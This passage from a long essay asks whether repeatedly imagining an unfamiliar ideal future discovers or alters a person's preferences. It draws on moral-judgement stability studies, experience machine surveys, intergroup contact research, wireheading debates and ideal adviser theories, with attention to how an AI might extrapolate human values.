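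Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one pair of patients, they took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds when they answered as usual. The closer the decision was for a participant, the more often she switched. To measure closeness, Boerstler and colleagues used all her answers to estimate how much weight she gave each detail, then added up a score for each patient and compared the two scores.

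These results point in different directions on the case of F. If people mostly waver on close calls, wavering poorly explains why someone would firmly reject F and later firmly accept it. But the answers of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants often moved by more than half the scale within a week, so even a large reversal could be ordinary instability. The safest way to tell whether it is would be to compare people who have dwelt on F with similar people who haven't.

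### Separating real change from noise

A person who changes her answer between sessions may have changed her values, or she may have been tired. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate these possibilities with a larger version of the kidney study. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Each session again had 60 pairwise choices, and the same six pairs appeared twice in every session.

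Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. The first, *response stability*, is the share of times a person gave their more common answer to a repeated choice. It runs from 0.5, for someone who chose each patient equally often, to 1, for someone who never switched. On average, people gave their less common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice.

The second, *model stability*, concerns the rule behind the answers. For each person and each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicted her choices from the patients' details. They then gave the models from two sessions the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and counted how often the models chose the same patient. Two models will sometimes agree by luck, so the measure corrects for that:

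model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means that the two models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more than chance would predict.

Taken together, the two measures can suggest different explanations. If a woman's answers to the repeated choices wobble but her model stays the same, her values may be steady and the choices hard. If her model changes as well, she may be giving new weight to some of the patients' details. The researchers divided people at the midpoint of each measure, which gave four groups:

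| Answers to repeated choices | Fitted model | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the details that mattered most to them |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They also came to rely on fewer details, from a more complicated start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They kept weighing many details in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They kept using many details but changed how much each one counted |

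These patterns still don't show which changes reflected considered judgement. People who came to rely on fewer details may have worked out what they cared about, in which case an AI should follow their later answers, or they may have got tired of comparing eight details at a time, in which case it should prefer the earlier ones. The group that kept changing the weights may have been reconsidering their values or answering at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone and also need to ask people for their reasons.

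Model stability is also hard to interpret because a model fitted to a few dozen answers is only an estimate, so two models of the same person will differ somewhat even if she never changes. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating people who always followed a fixed rule. In the larger study, models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated person agreed on 89% of all possible choices. Models fitted to different sessions of the same real person agreed on 80%, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Fitting error could therefore account for more than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't remove this error.

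An AI that learns from people's answers is less accurate when those answers are unstable. Keswani and colleagues trained three kinds of AI model to predict participants' choices. With one common type of model, trained separately for each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. Predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

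The choices people waver on are also the most useful to an AI trying to learn their values. An easy choice reveals little about how someone weighs years of life against time on a waiting list, because almost any weighting gives the same answer. A close call is more informative, but the person may answer it differently tomorrow. Judgements about unfamiliar futures may well include many close calls, and an AI can't ask about them hundreds of times without further exposing people to those futures.

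### Preferences about whole lives

Kidney choices concern other people and take a few seconds each, whereas a judgement about F is partly about what kind of life to live. The best-known evidence on that question comes from a thought experiment. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experiences she wanted while her body floated in a tank. She would not know that the experiences weren't real. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and he took this as a sign that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside.

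Another explanation is that people prefer the life they already have. Psychologists call it *status quo bias* when people favour an option just because it is the existing one. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this explanation by reversing the starting point. He asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could either stay or go back to reality. Almost nine in ten chose to stay when their real life in the story was in a maximum-security prison. A little under half stayed when they were given no details of their real life, and about half stayed when they were in reality a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

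If contact with reality mattered to people above everything else, most of them should have left the machine in all three versions. Yet many would leave a familiar life without knowing anything about the one outside, which is odd if people care only about pleasant experiences. De Brigard plausibly took the results as evidence of status quo bias, but wanting to keep one's present life need not be a bias. A person who leaves the machine loses everyone she has known, or thinks she has known, and she has good reason to care about that.

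The philosopher Dan Weijers argued in 2014 that De Brigard's stories also had distortions. When he gave people a version close to Nozick's original, roughly five in six refused the machine. He then tested a version in which neither option was the status quo. A stranger has already spent half his life in the machine and half outside it, without noticing the switches, and participants say which life would be better for him from now on. Their answers split almost evenly. Weijers concluded that this version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter.

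Participants in these surveys read a short story that told them which life was familiar, but they didn't actually get used to any life. The surveys therefore show that the starting point can change a preference about a whole life even without exposure. Someone who rejects F may do so partly because she doesn't live there, and a month of imagining F might weaken that reason by making F feel a little more like home. To find out how much of her rejection depends on the starting point, researchers could ask her to imagine that she already lives in F and can move to our world.

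### An experiment on imagined futures

No one appears to have published an experiment that repeatedly shows people descriptions of an ideal future and tests whether their judgement of it changes. Such an experiment would not be very hard to run, and it could be partly modelled on Pillai and colleagues' text-message study.

The researchers would first write several short descriptions of futures that are arguably good but that many people reject. They would give every participant the same facts about F and use a quiz to check that everyone understood them. To measure first reactions, they would ask participants to quickly rate how disgusting, frightening and appealing they found F. To measure considered judgements, they would ask participants to write down the best arguments they could find for and against F, decide whether they would want it for humanity in place of today's world, and explain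 why.

A few days later, the researchers would ask for the considered judgement again, and only people who had rejected F both times would continue. This would remove many of those who were wavering, but not all, so the experiment would still need a comparison group that doesn't dwell on F.

Keeping information equal is the hardest part, because a person who imagines F every day will think of arguments that others miss. A pilot group could deal with much of this by imagining F for two weeks and recording every argument that occurred to them, for and against. The researchers would turn these into a fixed list and then assign the main participants at random to four groups:

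| Group | Daily task for two weeks | Reads the list of arguments before judging again? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Imagines an ordinary day in F | Yes |
| B | Imagines an ordinary day in a different strange future | Yes |
| C | None | Yes |
| D | None | No |

If group C accepted F more often than group D, the arguments would have changed some minds. If group A accepted F more often than group C, dwelling on F would have added something that reading the arguments did not. Group B controls for the possibility that two weeks of imagining any strange future might make people more open to all strange futures. It also allows F to be compared with a future that has had just as much attention, which matters because Mrkva and Van Boven found that liking depends on how often people see one thing relative to others.

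The researchers would repeat both measurements of everyone's response to F at the end of the two weeks, and again three months later without any further exposure. If group A's acceptance had faded by then, it would look like the temporary suppression that researchers see after extinction. If group A stopped finding F disgusting but rejected it as often as group C, desensitisation would be mostly a problem for methods that rely on people's reactions, and less of a problem for CEV. If group A's considered judgements moved as well, the researchers could use the participants' written explanations to check whether they had found a new argument persuasive or had stopped caring about an old one.

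The experiment would need several hundred people at least. As a rough guide, suppose 14% of people in group C reversed their judgement, as in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, and 24% did in group A. The researchers would need about 240 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. For a rise from 14% to 19%, they would need about 860 in each group. People who had rejected F twice would probably reverse less often than this, so the researchers should use a pilot study to set the sample size.

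Participants might also guess what the researchers hoped to find, since someone who has spent ten minutes a day on F for two weeks can see that the study is about F. The researchers could use a cover story, such as that the study is about how vividly people imagine things. They could also ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing, and check whether the result held among those who guessed wrong.

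Yudkowsky invented his world and kept adding to it, which may have mattered in his case. Even in a well-run study, the participants would imagine a world that somebody else had fixed in advance. The researchers could let them add details, but then each person would judge a different future from the one she had rejected.

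## Is the changed preference a discovery or an alteration?

Even if the experiment found that dwelling on F changes people's considered judgements, we wouldn't know whether they had discovered something about what they want or acquired a new want. The difference matters for an AI that extrapolates values, because it should correct for people's ignorance without treating the effects of tampering as their real wishes.

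### The case for discovery

People often reject things because they don't know them well. A man who has never eaten sushi refuses it because he expects raw fish to be disgusting. Then a friend persuades him to try some, and he loves it and starts eating it every week. Most people would say he had been wrong about sushi. The woman who rejected F may have been wrong in the same way, if she rejected it because it seemed strange and a month of imagining it made it familiar.

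Not every acquired taste fits this description. Almost everyone dislikes the burn of chilli at first. In 1980 the psychologists Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller reported that people who like chilli are only slightly less sensitive to the burn than people who don't. They have come to enjoy nearly the same sensation that others dislike. Unlike the man who tried sushi, a child who expects chilli to burn has predicted correctly, so learning to like it seems more like an alteration, though a harmless one.

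Studies of prejudice give the discovery view better support. After the US Merchant Marine began to desegregate in the 1940s, white seamen who had taken more voyages with black seamen had more positive racial attitudes. Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) cite this result in *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, which combines 515 studies of contact between groups, with about 250,000 participants from 38 countries. People with more contact tended to be less prejudiced, but the average correlation was about −0.21, so contact accounted for only about 4% of the variation in prejudice.

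People who have more contact with a group tend to be less prejudiced against it, and this is probably not just because tolerant people seek out more contact. If it were, the correlation between contact and prejudice should be weaker among people who can't choose whether to have contact, but it was stronger, at −0.28 compared with −0.22 for people with a free choice. In true experiments it was −0.34. People's attitudes also improved towards the whole group, not just the individuals they had met.

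The size of the effect is uncertain. Small studies with weak results often go unpublished, and when Pettigrew and Tropp corrected for this with one method, the overall effect was no longer significant. But a correlation of about −0.11 remained among 118 samples from better-controlled studies. According to *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), Paluck, Green and Green later looked for studies that randomly assigned people to contact and measured prejudice after a delay. They found only 27, and judged the evidence relevant to policy to be narrower and more mixed than the overall average suggests.

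If contact does reduce prejudice, most people would count the change as a correction. A man who despises neighbours he has never met has a false picture of them, and an AI that extrapolated from his contempt would be acting on his ignorance.

But he may not have learned many facts. Pettigrew and Tropp (2008), in *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice*, compared three explanations: contact teaches people about the other group, makes them less anxious about its members, or helps them empathise. For each, they estimated how strongly contact was linked to the proposed cause, and how strongly that cause was linked to prejudice, controlling for contact. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association between contact and prejudice that the explanation covers. This is about 6% for knowledge and about 30% each for anxiety and empathy, though the three overlap, so the shares can't be added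 together. *Assessing the Effects of a Real-Life Contact Intervention on Prejudice* likewise notes that giving people information without contact has had mixed results.

These figures rule out the simplest version of the discovery view, in which people change their minds because they learn new facts. A defender can reasonably reply that being afraid of harmless people is a mistake even for someone who knows all the facts about them, and that empathy is a kind of understanding. But desensitisation would also reduce anxiety about people who really were dangerous. Pettigrew and Tropp suggest that mere exposure may partly explain why contact works, and mere exposure can increase liking even for nonsense words.

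### The case for alteration

Exposure can also get people used to cruelty, through much the same gradual approach that a therapist uses to treat a phobia of spiders. The military dictatorship that ruled Greece from 1967 to 1974 had its military police train conscripts to torture prisoners. In 1988, the psychologist Mika Haritos-Fatouros described this training, having interviewed some of these men after the dictatorship fell. At first the conscripts carried food to the prisoners, and officers occasionally ordered them to hit one. Then they stood guard while other men tortured prisoners. Later they joined in group beatings, and eventually they tortured prisoners themselves.

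The training involved more than exposure, since instructors also beat the recruits, demanded complete obedience and taught them to see the prisoners as enemies of the nation. The case is also better evidence about feelings and conduct than about considered judgements. But it is a clear counterexample to the idea that familiarity simply removes ignorance. A conscript who recoiled from the first beating he saw had understood it correctly, and months later he minded beatings less even though he knew much more about them.

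The woman who accepts F could be like the man who tried sushi or like the conscript. She can't easily tell which by looking inward, because in both cases she would feel that she had got over needless squeamishness.

### Can people be wrong about what they want?

Kaj Sotala thinks it is usually confused to call the changed preference a discovery. He criticizes an argument about *wireheading*, which means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, whatever is happening in the world. Many people say they don't want this, and a common reply is that they are mistaken, because after wireheading they would want it to continue.

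In *You cannot be mistaken about (not) wanting to wirehead* (2010), Sotala argues that the brain has separate systems for pleasure and for wanting. He cites rats that compulsively pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. Researchers first thought the lever gave the rats pleasure, but according to Sotala it stimulated their urge to seek things. So a surgeon could wirehead a woman so that she wanted nothing else, or so that she enjoyed every minute while wanting it to stop. Her attitude afterwards would depend on the surgeon's method, so it can't show what she really wanted before.

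Sotala then imagines *anti-wireheading*. Someone rewires a person's brain so that she is in excruciating pain but tries to stay that way, and compulsively tries to get the pain back if it stops. She now wants this, but hardly anyone would say she was wrong not to want it before. Sotala concludes that a person who didn't want X, tried it and then wanted it has changed. She may have been wrong about whether she would like X, but he thinks that is separate from whether she wanted it.

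He sees a problem here for value extrapolation. An AI might work out what people would want if they were more intelligent, but it could just as well work out what they would want after any other change to their brains. A proposal for extrapolating values therefore has to explain why one of these changes has more authority than the others.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose comment had prompted the essay, replied that he had meant an AI that would predict what people would want if they knew what wireheading felt like, not what they would want after it had been done to them. He asked Sotala to imagine choosing between two unfamiliar flavours of ice cream, one red and one blue. Sotala prefers the red one because he likes red and knows nothing else about the flavours. An AI then tells him that he would choose the blue one if he knew how both tasted. Dai suggested that Sotala would then switch.

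Sotala agreed that he would, but only because he had wanted the tastier ice cream all along. If he had wanted the tastiest ice cream *that isn't blue*, the AI's prediction would have made no difference. In the same way, someone who wants the best possible life without wireheading has already taken into account that wireheading would feel better than anything else. Sotala concludes from the ice cream example that information can change a choice without changing the preference behind it.

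This is a good answer, but it assumes a definite preference behind the choice. Take a woman who objects to F because it has no textbooks. If she mainly wants people to understand science, she might accept F once she learns that people there understand it better than we do. If she wants scientific knowledge to be public for its own sake, that fact shouldn't change her mind. She may never have had to decide between the two, and a month of imagining F could lead her to favor one without noticing.

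One of Sotala's readers thought his conclusion was too strong and compared the sushi case with that of a committed vegetarian who is forced to eat beef. The vegetarian likes it so much that he can't stop, although this distresses him terribly. The stories are similar, but it seems natural to say that the first man was wrong about sushi and the vegetarian was right about beef. The difference is that the first man refused sushi because he thought it would taste bad, while the vegetarian's objection had nothing to do with taste. An AI would therefore need to know why a person held a preference to decide whether exposure has corrected it.

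Discovery and alteration can be hard to tell apart even when everyone agrees on the facts. A later example is an exchange in the comments on *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. A commenter described small children who eat all the sweets they want, feel sick, and then start to prefer food that suits their bodies. The commenter thought the desire for sweets had served their health all along, though the children weren't wise enough to know it.

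Byrnes disagreed. He thinks the child really did value eating lots of sweets, and that feeling sick then changed how the child's brain values the idea, so now it seems unappealing. In his summary, the opposing view was that the child had misunderstood its own preferences. The commenter preferred the word "ill-considered" to "wrong". He accepted everything in Byrnes's description and was adding to it, so he saw no conflict between the two accounts. He also compared such choices to buying something because of a false advertisement, since the child's mental picture had left out the stomach ache.

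Byrnes and the commenter agree about what happens to the child, so watching more children wouldn't settle their dispute. An AI may not have to settle it, because it can ask instead whether an accurate picture of the consequences would have changed the child's choice. For sweets the answer is often yes, but for F no one knows what the accurate picture is.

### Preferences that follow the options

An *adaptive preference* is one that a person forms by adjusting to their circumstances or options. The philosopher Jon Elster made the idea well known in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, though he has learned nothing about them. Elster thinks this kind of adjustment happens without the person's awareness, unlike deliberately training oneself to be content with what one has.

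He also suggests a way to tell adaptation from learning. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she prefers it because she now knows both ways of living, she should still prefer it after she has to move back. If she prefers whichever place she happens to live in, her preference has only adapted to her options.

Elster's idea supports the alteration view even when no surgery or force is involved, because a preference can be suspect for how it arose even if the person is calm, sincere and well informed. But the same objection applies to her preferences at time 1. A woman who can't live in F has a motive to find fault with it, just as the fox did with the grapes. If she later hears that an AI is about to build F, she has a motive to like it. To rule out both kinds of adaptation, an AI would have to ask what she thinks of F when she believes it is available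 but not inevitable.

### Experiences that nobody can judge in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), discusses experiences that teach a person something she could not have learned any other way and also change what she cares about. In one of her examples, you have the chance to become a vampire, and your friends who have done it love it and tell you that you can't understand until you try. Her main real-life example is having a first child. A woman who wants no children can't consult her own experience of being a parent, and if she has a child she may come to care about different things.

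Paul thinks such a person can't choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and working out how much she would value it. If she follows her present preferences, she ignores the person she might become, but if she follows the new ones, she defers to someone who doesn't exist yet. Paul suggests she could instead choose based on whether she wants to find out what the new life and her new preferences would be like.

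For Paul, then, discovery and alteration can be the same event. The new mother learns what it is like to have a child, and she learns it by way of an experience that also changes her. No one can give her the knowledge first to see whether it would have changed her preferences by itself. (This is also awkward for philosophers who define a person's good as what she would want if she were fully informed.)

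On Paul's view, the woman who only *imagines* F has a weaker claim to have discovered what she prefers. If nobody can know what a radically different life is like without living it, she can't learn what F is like from a month of imagining it. She may have found new arguments, or noticed features of F that she had overlooked, but part of what she now likes is a life she has made up.

### A pill that changes what you want

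The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would painlessly remove his attachments to his spouse, family, friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These desires are easier to satisfy, so over his lifetime he would get more of what he wanted. We can add that he would be glad to have taken the pill. Would that justify giving it to him?

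People appeal to later approval in ordinary life. The commenter who discussed sweets with Byrnes lets his daughter eat what she likes on Sundays but would stop her from playing in a busy street. He gives the same reason for both: he expects her to be glad of it when she grows up. But she will probably care about being alive and healthy however he handles Sundays, whereas Arneson would approve of the pill only if he took it, and would not later regret refusing it.

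That difference can't be the whole answer, because education also creates the attitudes that lead people to approve of it later. Someone who never learns to read won't miss novels. If we disregarded every approval that depends on the change, we would have to disregard most people's gratitude to their teachers.

A better objection is that approval of the pill is worthless *as evidence*. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone approves of a change should affect our opinion of it as follows:

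odds that the change is good, given approval = prior odds × (chance of approval if it is good ÷ chance of approval if it is bad)

The pill guarantees approval whether the change is good or bad, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Exposure to an imagined future is less extreme. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that F is good, and that a month of dwelling on a future leads 60% of people to accept it if it is good and 50% if it is bad. One person's acceptance of F should raise our estimate only to about 12%. If only 5% of people came to accept a bad future, the same acceptance would raise our estimate to about 57%. These numbers are invented, but they show why an AI would need to know how often people come to accept bad futures before it could learn much from their response to F.

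Later approval can still matter for other reasons. If Arneson swallowed the pill by accident, his friends would have to deal with him as he was now, and forcing him to go back to mountain biking would be hard to defend. So a preference can deserve respect once a person has it, even if it doesn't justify the process that produced it.

### Four tests

An AI could use four questions to judge a change of preference. Did the person gain new information? Would she have endorsed the process beforehand? Does the change survive a delay? Would the same process have made her accept anything? The table applies these questions to the cases above. The answers for the invented cases follow from how the cases are set up, and some of the other answers are only rough judgements.

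| Change | New information? | Endorsed beforehand? | Survives a delay? | Acceptance of anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming to like sushi | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| Losing a prejudice through contact | Some | Often not | Often unknown | No |
| Going off sweets after feeling sick | Yes | Probably not | Usually | No |
| Getting used to torturing prisoners | Some | Probably not | Unknown | To a large extent |
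| Taking Arneson's pill | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-wireheading | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the **new information** test, a changed preference is a discovery if the person learned something new. This rightly rejects the pill and anti-wireheading. But it wrongly accepts the conscripts' change, because they learned a good deal about torture, including that nobody would punish them for it. The AI would also have to check that the information was a good reason for the change. The test can also wrongly reject a change. Someone who has always known that house spiders are harmless may learn very little in therapy that rids her of her fear of them, but she is right to welcome the result.

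Wei Dai proposed a finer version that lists the causes of changes in what people want. He suggested accepting changes that come from new evidence, from working out the consequences of existing beliefs, or from correcting an earlier reasoning error. He would reject changes that come from new errors or brain damage, and he thought forgetting and deliberate brain modification should be judged case by case. His list is useful when the cause is known, but a month of imagining F could involve several of these causes at once, and the woman may be unable to say which one changed her mind.

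**Endorsement beforehand.** Another of Sotala's readers thought that rewiring someone's brain could be acceptable only if the person gave informed consent in advance. This test protects Arneson from the pill, but Sotala had already seen that an anti-wirehead, who wants to stay in pain, would refuse any treatment that restored her. A committed bigot might likewise refuse to meet the people he despises because he is afraid of coming to like them. The test lets a person's current self veto the change, regardless of how she came to be that way.

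Relying on a person's consent can also justify too much. One reader suggested that a person might welcome a series of small improvements to her mind, each making the next look desirable, until she was one step from wireheading and saw nothing wrong with it. He meant this as an argument for wireheading, but it is a better reason to be wary of treating her consent as proof that the changes are good.

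Asking about the kind of process helps with some of these cases. The bigot might agree that people should generally meet others before judging them, even if he hates where that would lead him. The commenter in the exchange with Byrnes made the related point that people resist a change in their values mostly because they distrust the process, and less because the change is large. But an anti-wirehead might still reject every process that could relieve her pain.

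**Surviving a delay.** Waiting to see whether a changed preference lasts can rule out moods and passing enthusiasms, such as the shifts in Simon's job-choice task. It can't rule out changes made by the pill or anti-wireheading, which are permanent by design. It can also wrongly reject a good change, because a former bigot's old anxiety may return even if his old opinion doesn't. Elster's test is somewhat better because it changes the person's options instead of letting time pass, but someone who had taken the pill would pass that test too.

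**Acceptance of anything.** Contact between groups doesn't make people like everyone they meet, which counts in its favour. Visintin, Voci and colleagues (2017) cite growing evidence that bad experiences with members of another group worsen people's views of it and can counteract the effect of good experiences. *The Wallpaper Effect* reports that contact reduces prejudice less among minorities (−0.18) than among majorities (−0.23), and one proposed explanation is that minorities are treated worse during contact. If so, people are responding partly to what the other group is like, or at least to how its members behave. By contrast, the pill could have made Arneson want anything, and the Greek training could presumably have turned the conscripts against almost any group of prisoners.

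But a process can be selective in a bad way. Propaganda that makes people accept cruelty towards one minority, and nothing else, would pass this test. The test can also reject a process that does some good. Travel may make a person more tolerant of nearly every unfamiliar custom, including a few she should object to, but most of the disgust she loses may have had no basis.

This test may be the most useful of the four for imagined futures. Researchers could try it by having some people dwell on futures that almost everyone considers bad, such as a comfortable society that depends on slavery. They would need to be careful, since participants might come to want those futures. The test is also limited because it needs examples that people agree are bad, while an AI would most need help with futures that people disagree about. A person who still firmly rejects slavery after a month of imagining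 it may be easy to win over to a future whose faults are harder to see.

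## Can an ideal adviser examine every future without being changed by it?

Later philosophers developed Sidgwick's suggestion into *full-information accounts*, according to which what is good for a person is what they would want if they were fully and vividly informed. These accounts may not resolve the case of the woman who rejects F at time 1 and accepts it at time 2. An AI could set both judgements aside and consult a version of her who knows everything about F and its alternatives, but that version would have to get to know F, and doing so may be what changed her mind.

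### Advice from a better-informed self

The simplest desire-based theory holds that whatever a person desires is good for them. It fails when people are mistaken, as Fred was about the boxes. Defining a person's good as what they would desire if they had all the facts also fails. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), an essay by Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson (who posted as crazy88), gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. It would be good for her to look up the start time, but if she were fully informed, she would not want to, because she would already know it.

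In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton dealt with this by turning the informed self into an adviser. On his account, a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of them, who makes no errors of reasoning, would want the actual person to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated or that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

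Rosati (1995) named such views "Ideal Advisor" theories. An *ideal adviser* is the fully informed version of a person, who says what the actual person should want. According to Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, the adviser must know the facts about the world and its laws, the person's history, her physical and psychological makeup, and every possibility open to her.

Advising Lonnie is easy, because his adviser needs only a little medical knowledge and both Lonnies want the actual one to feel better. Advising someone about F is harder, because the adviser may no longer share her outlook, and Railton gives no standard for adjusting the advice to fit. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, imagines an informed self who has gone through a religious conversion that the facts allowed but did not require. This self wants his unconverted counterpart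 to convert too, and it is hard to see why the counterpart should. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent doesn't solve this, because benevolence means promoting a person's good, which the theory was meant to define.

Shemmer proposes that, at a minimum, the adviser must be able to justify the advice to the person herself or, failing that, to someone she has good reason to trust. This condition is hard to meet for F. An adviser persuaded by an argument for F could pass the argument on, but one who came to favor F because it stopped seeming strange could tell the woman only that she would get used to it, which she may already believe and dislike.

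### Brandt's therapy for desires

Richard Brandt made vivid information part of a test for individual desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people rationally desire, and he proposed to identify rational desires by a procedure he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, and Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describe how it works:

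1. The person takes something she wants, or wants to avoid, for its own sake and not as a means to something else.
2. She gathers the relevant information, drawing on the science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic. A piece of information is relevant if thinking about it would affect particular desires.
3. She represents this information to herself repeatedly, as vividly as possible, and at an appropriate time.
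4. She keeps out every other influence, including other people's prestige, evaluative language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced states such as relaxation.
5. If the desire would survive this process, or the process would produce it, the desire is rational. If it would fade, it is irrational.

Brandt thought that desires often fail to survive repeated thought about the facts when they rest on false beliefs, when other people have instilled them artificially, when they generalise from an untypical experience, or when early deprivation has exaggerated them. A man who hates all dogs because one bit him as a child might keep calling to mind that most dogs never bite anyone. If his hatred faded, Brandt would call it irrational.

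Brandt's procedure closely resembles desensitisation because he built it from methods that therapists already used. In systematic desensitisation, developed by the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe in the 1950s, a patient relaxes and imagines a series of increasingly frightening scenes. Brandt ruled out the relaxation but kept the repeated imagining. He also used the psychologists' term, writing that some desires "resist extinction".

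Suppose the woman who rejects F spends every evening for a month vividly picturing accurate information about it. Nobody praises F or rewards her for liking it, and her aversion fades. By Brandt's definition, the aversion was irrational. The definition therefore counts the change as a correction, when the open question was whether exposure corrects a preference or merely wears it down.

Brandt could reply that only the effect of the information counts, and that any fading due to repetition alone should be ignored. But repetition is part of his procedure, and the woman can't easily separate the two effects. The rules in step 4 give some protection. They exclude the training that got Greek conscripts used to torturing prisoners, because the instructors beat the conscripts and demanded obedience. The rules give less protection against a gentle process that uses only true descriptions.

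In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper quotes Brandt's statement that a desire is irrational only to the extent that "repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". She argues in the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* that he confuses conditioning with deliberation, so his test distinguishes healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones.

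She also contrasts two ways to read the test. On what she calls the democratic reading, a desire that survives is rational whatever the reason it survives. On the elite reading, it survives only because the person recognises that it is rational. The elite reading would suit the woman better, since she could keep her aversion to F if she saw good grounds for it. But she would then need another way to tell which desires are rational, which is what Brandt's procedure was meant to provide.

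The test also too readily counts desires as rational when they are hard to change. Sennett gives the example of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, his job and his friends. If no amount of vivid information would remove his desire to drink, the desire counts as rational. Brandt accepted such results, even for desires that resist change only because people learned them so firmly when they were young. Because the test partly measures how well a desire resists change, an aversion to F that the woman picked up in early childhood might pass, while one she reached by careful thought as an adult might fail.

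### Vivid according to whom?

The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected in 1990 that vividness can distort a desire as well as correct it. A man who enjoys eating with friends might not want to eat in company again if he vividly pictured what was going on in their digestive tracts, but this hardly shows that his original desire was irrational. Similarly, an honest official who has turned down a bribe might accept it if he spent long enough picturing the house it would buy, though he would have learned nothing new about bribery.

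Repetition might help the diner, because his disgust would probably fade after enough meals, but it could also weaken the official's honesty. To decide which change to trust, we have to rely on our own view that dining with friends is fine and taking bribes is not. Brandt wanted a test that anyone could apply without such views.

Velleman objects that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that different representations may affect a person's desires differently. Suppose people in F don't discuss science in public. The woman could read this as a line in a report. She could also watch a film in which a dinner guest hushes a child who has started to explain gravity, or read a novel in which the same child works out gravity for herself and is overjoyed. All three could be accurate, but the film might put her off F and the novel might make her want it.

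Brandt asks for an "ideally vivid" representation, but the film and the novel may be equally vivid. Choosing the fairer one would require a judgement about what matters in F, and the procedure is designed to exclude value judgements. If she were shown both, someone would still have to decide how much time she spends on each. There may be no single fact about what she would want after vivid exposure to the truth about F.

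### One adviser, many lives

Gibbard and Velleman's objections arise even if the adviser looks at only one future. David Sobel's arguments in a 1994 article concern an adviser who has to compare many. As Muehlhauser and Williamson explain, he starts from two claims. The first is that some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them, which is close to Paul's view of transformative experience. The second is that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel considers two ways an adviser might still sample all the lives.

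In the **serial model**, the adviser lives each life in turn and remembers them all, so earlier lives affect how she experiences later ones. Campbell's example is the assassination of John F. Kennedy. An adviser who samples many lives that include November 1963 can be shocked by the news only the first time, but a person living any one of those lives would be shocked by it.

This is worse than ordinary bias, because the adviser can never experience the second world she visits as a native does. She wants to know what it is like to live in F for people who have never lived anywhere else. If she arrives with memories of our world, she will miss textbooks, which the people in F have never heard of. If she goes to F first, she may then come to our world and find it rude that people talk about science on the bus.

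The **amnesia model** avoids this by wiping her memory after each life. She lives in F as a native would, then does the same in our world. When she has finished, all her memories return and she compares the lives.

But by then the lives are no longer as vivid as when she lived them. She has only memories, and she recalls each life as someone who also remembers all the others. A woman who was devout in one life and an atheist in the next may recall exactly what she felt while praying, but without the faith that made it matter to her. Sobel argues that suddenly remembering a life can be very unlike living it, so the adviser may judge it badly. He also worries that the process would drive her insane. We could require her to stay sane, but an adviser who could stand all this might be too unlike the actual woman to speak for her.

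Rosati raises a different objection to the ideal adviser. Norlin (1995), who reviewed her article, explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Someone can try two flavours of ice cream without becoming a different person, but to appreciate both of these lives from the inside, the adviser would need to be able to take on either character. Rosati thinks someone so adaptable would have no personality of her own left to prefer one life to the other. Norlin replies that this makes such an adviser hard to imagine, but doesn't prove that one is impossible.

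Rosati also objects that even if the adviser keeps a definite personality, the actual person may not care what the adviser wants. The adviser may have had to acquire sympathies that the actual person lacks. The woman who rejects F could say that an adviser who feels at home in F is no longer her.

Loeb (1995) explains why this is so damaging. Full-information accounts combine the appealing ideas that a person's good must be connected to what can move her and that her informed motives are better than her uninformed ones. The two ideas are compatible in Lonnie's case, but they conflict when the information that improves a person's understanding also changes her so much that her informed motives no longer have much to do with what moves her now.

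Loeb also had practical doubts, which the writer Gwern summarises in *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate. An adviser would need lifetimes to learn enough. Limiting her to the science of her day, as Brandt did, would make a person's good depend on when that person happened to live.

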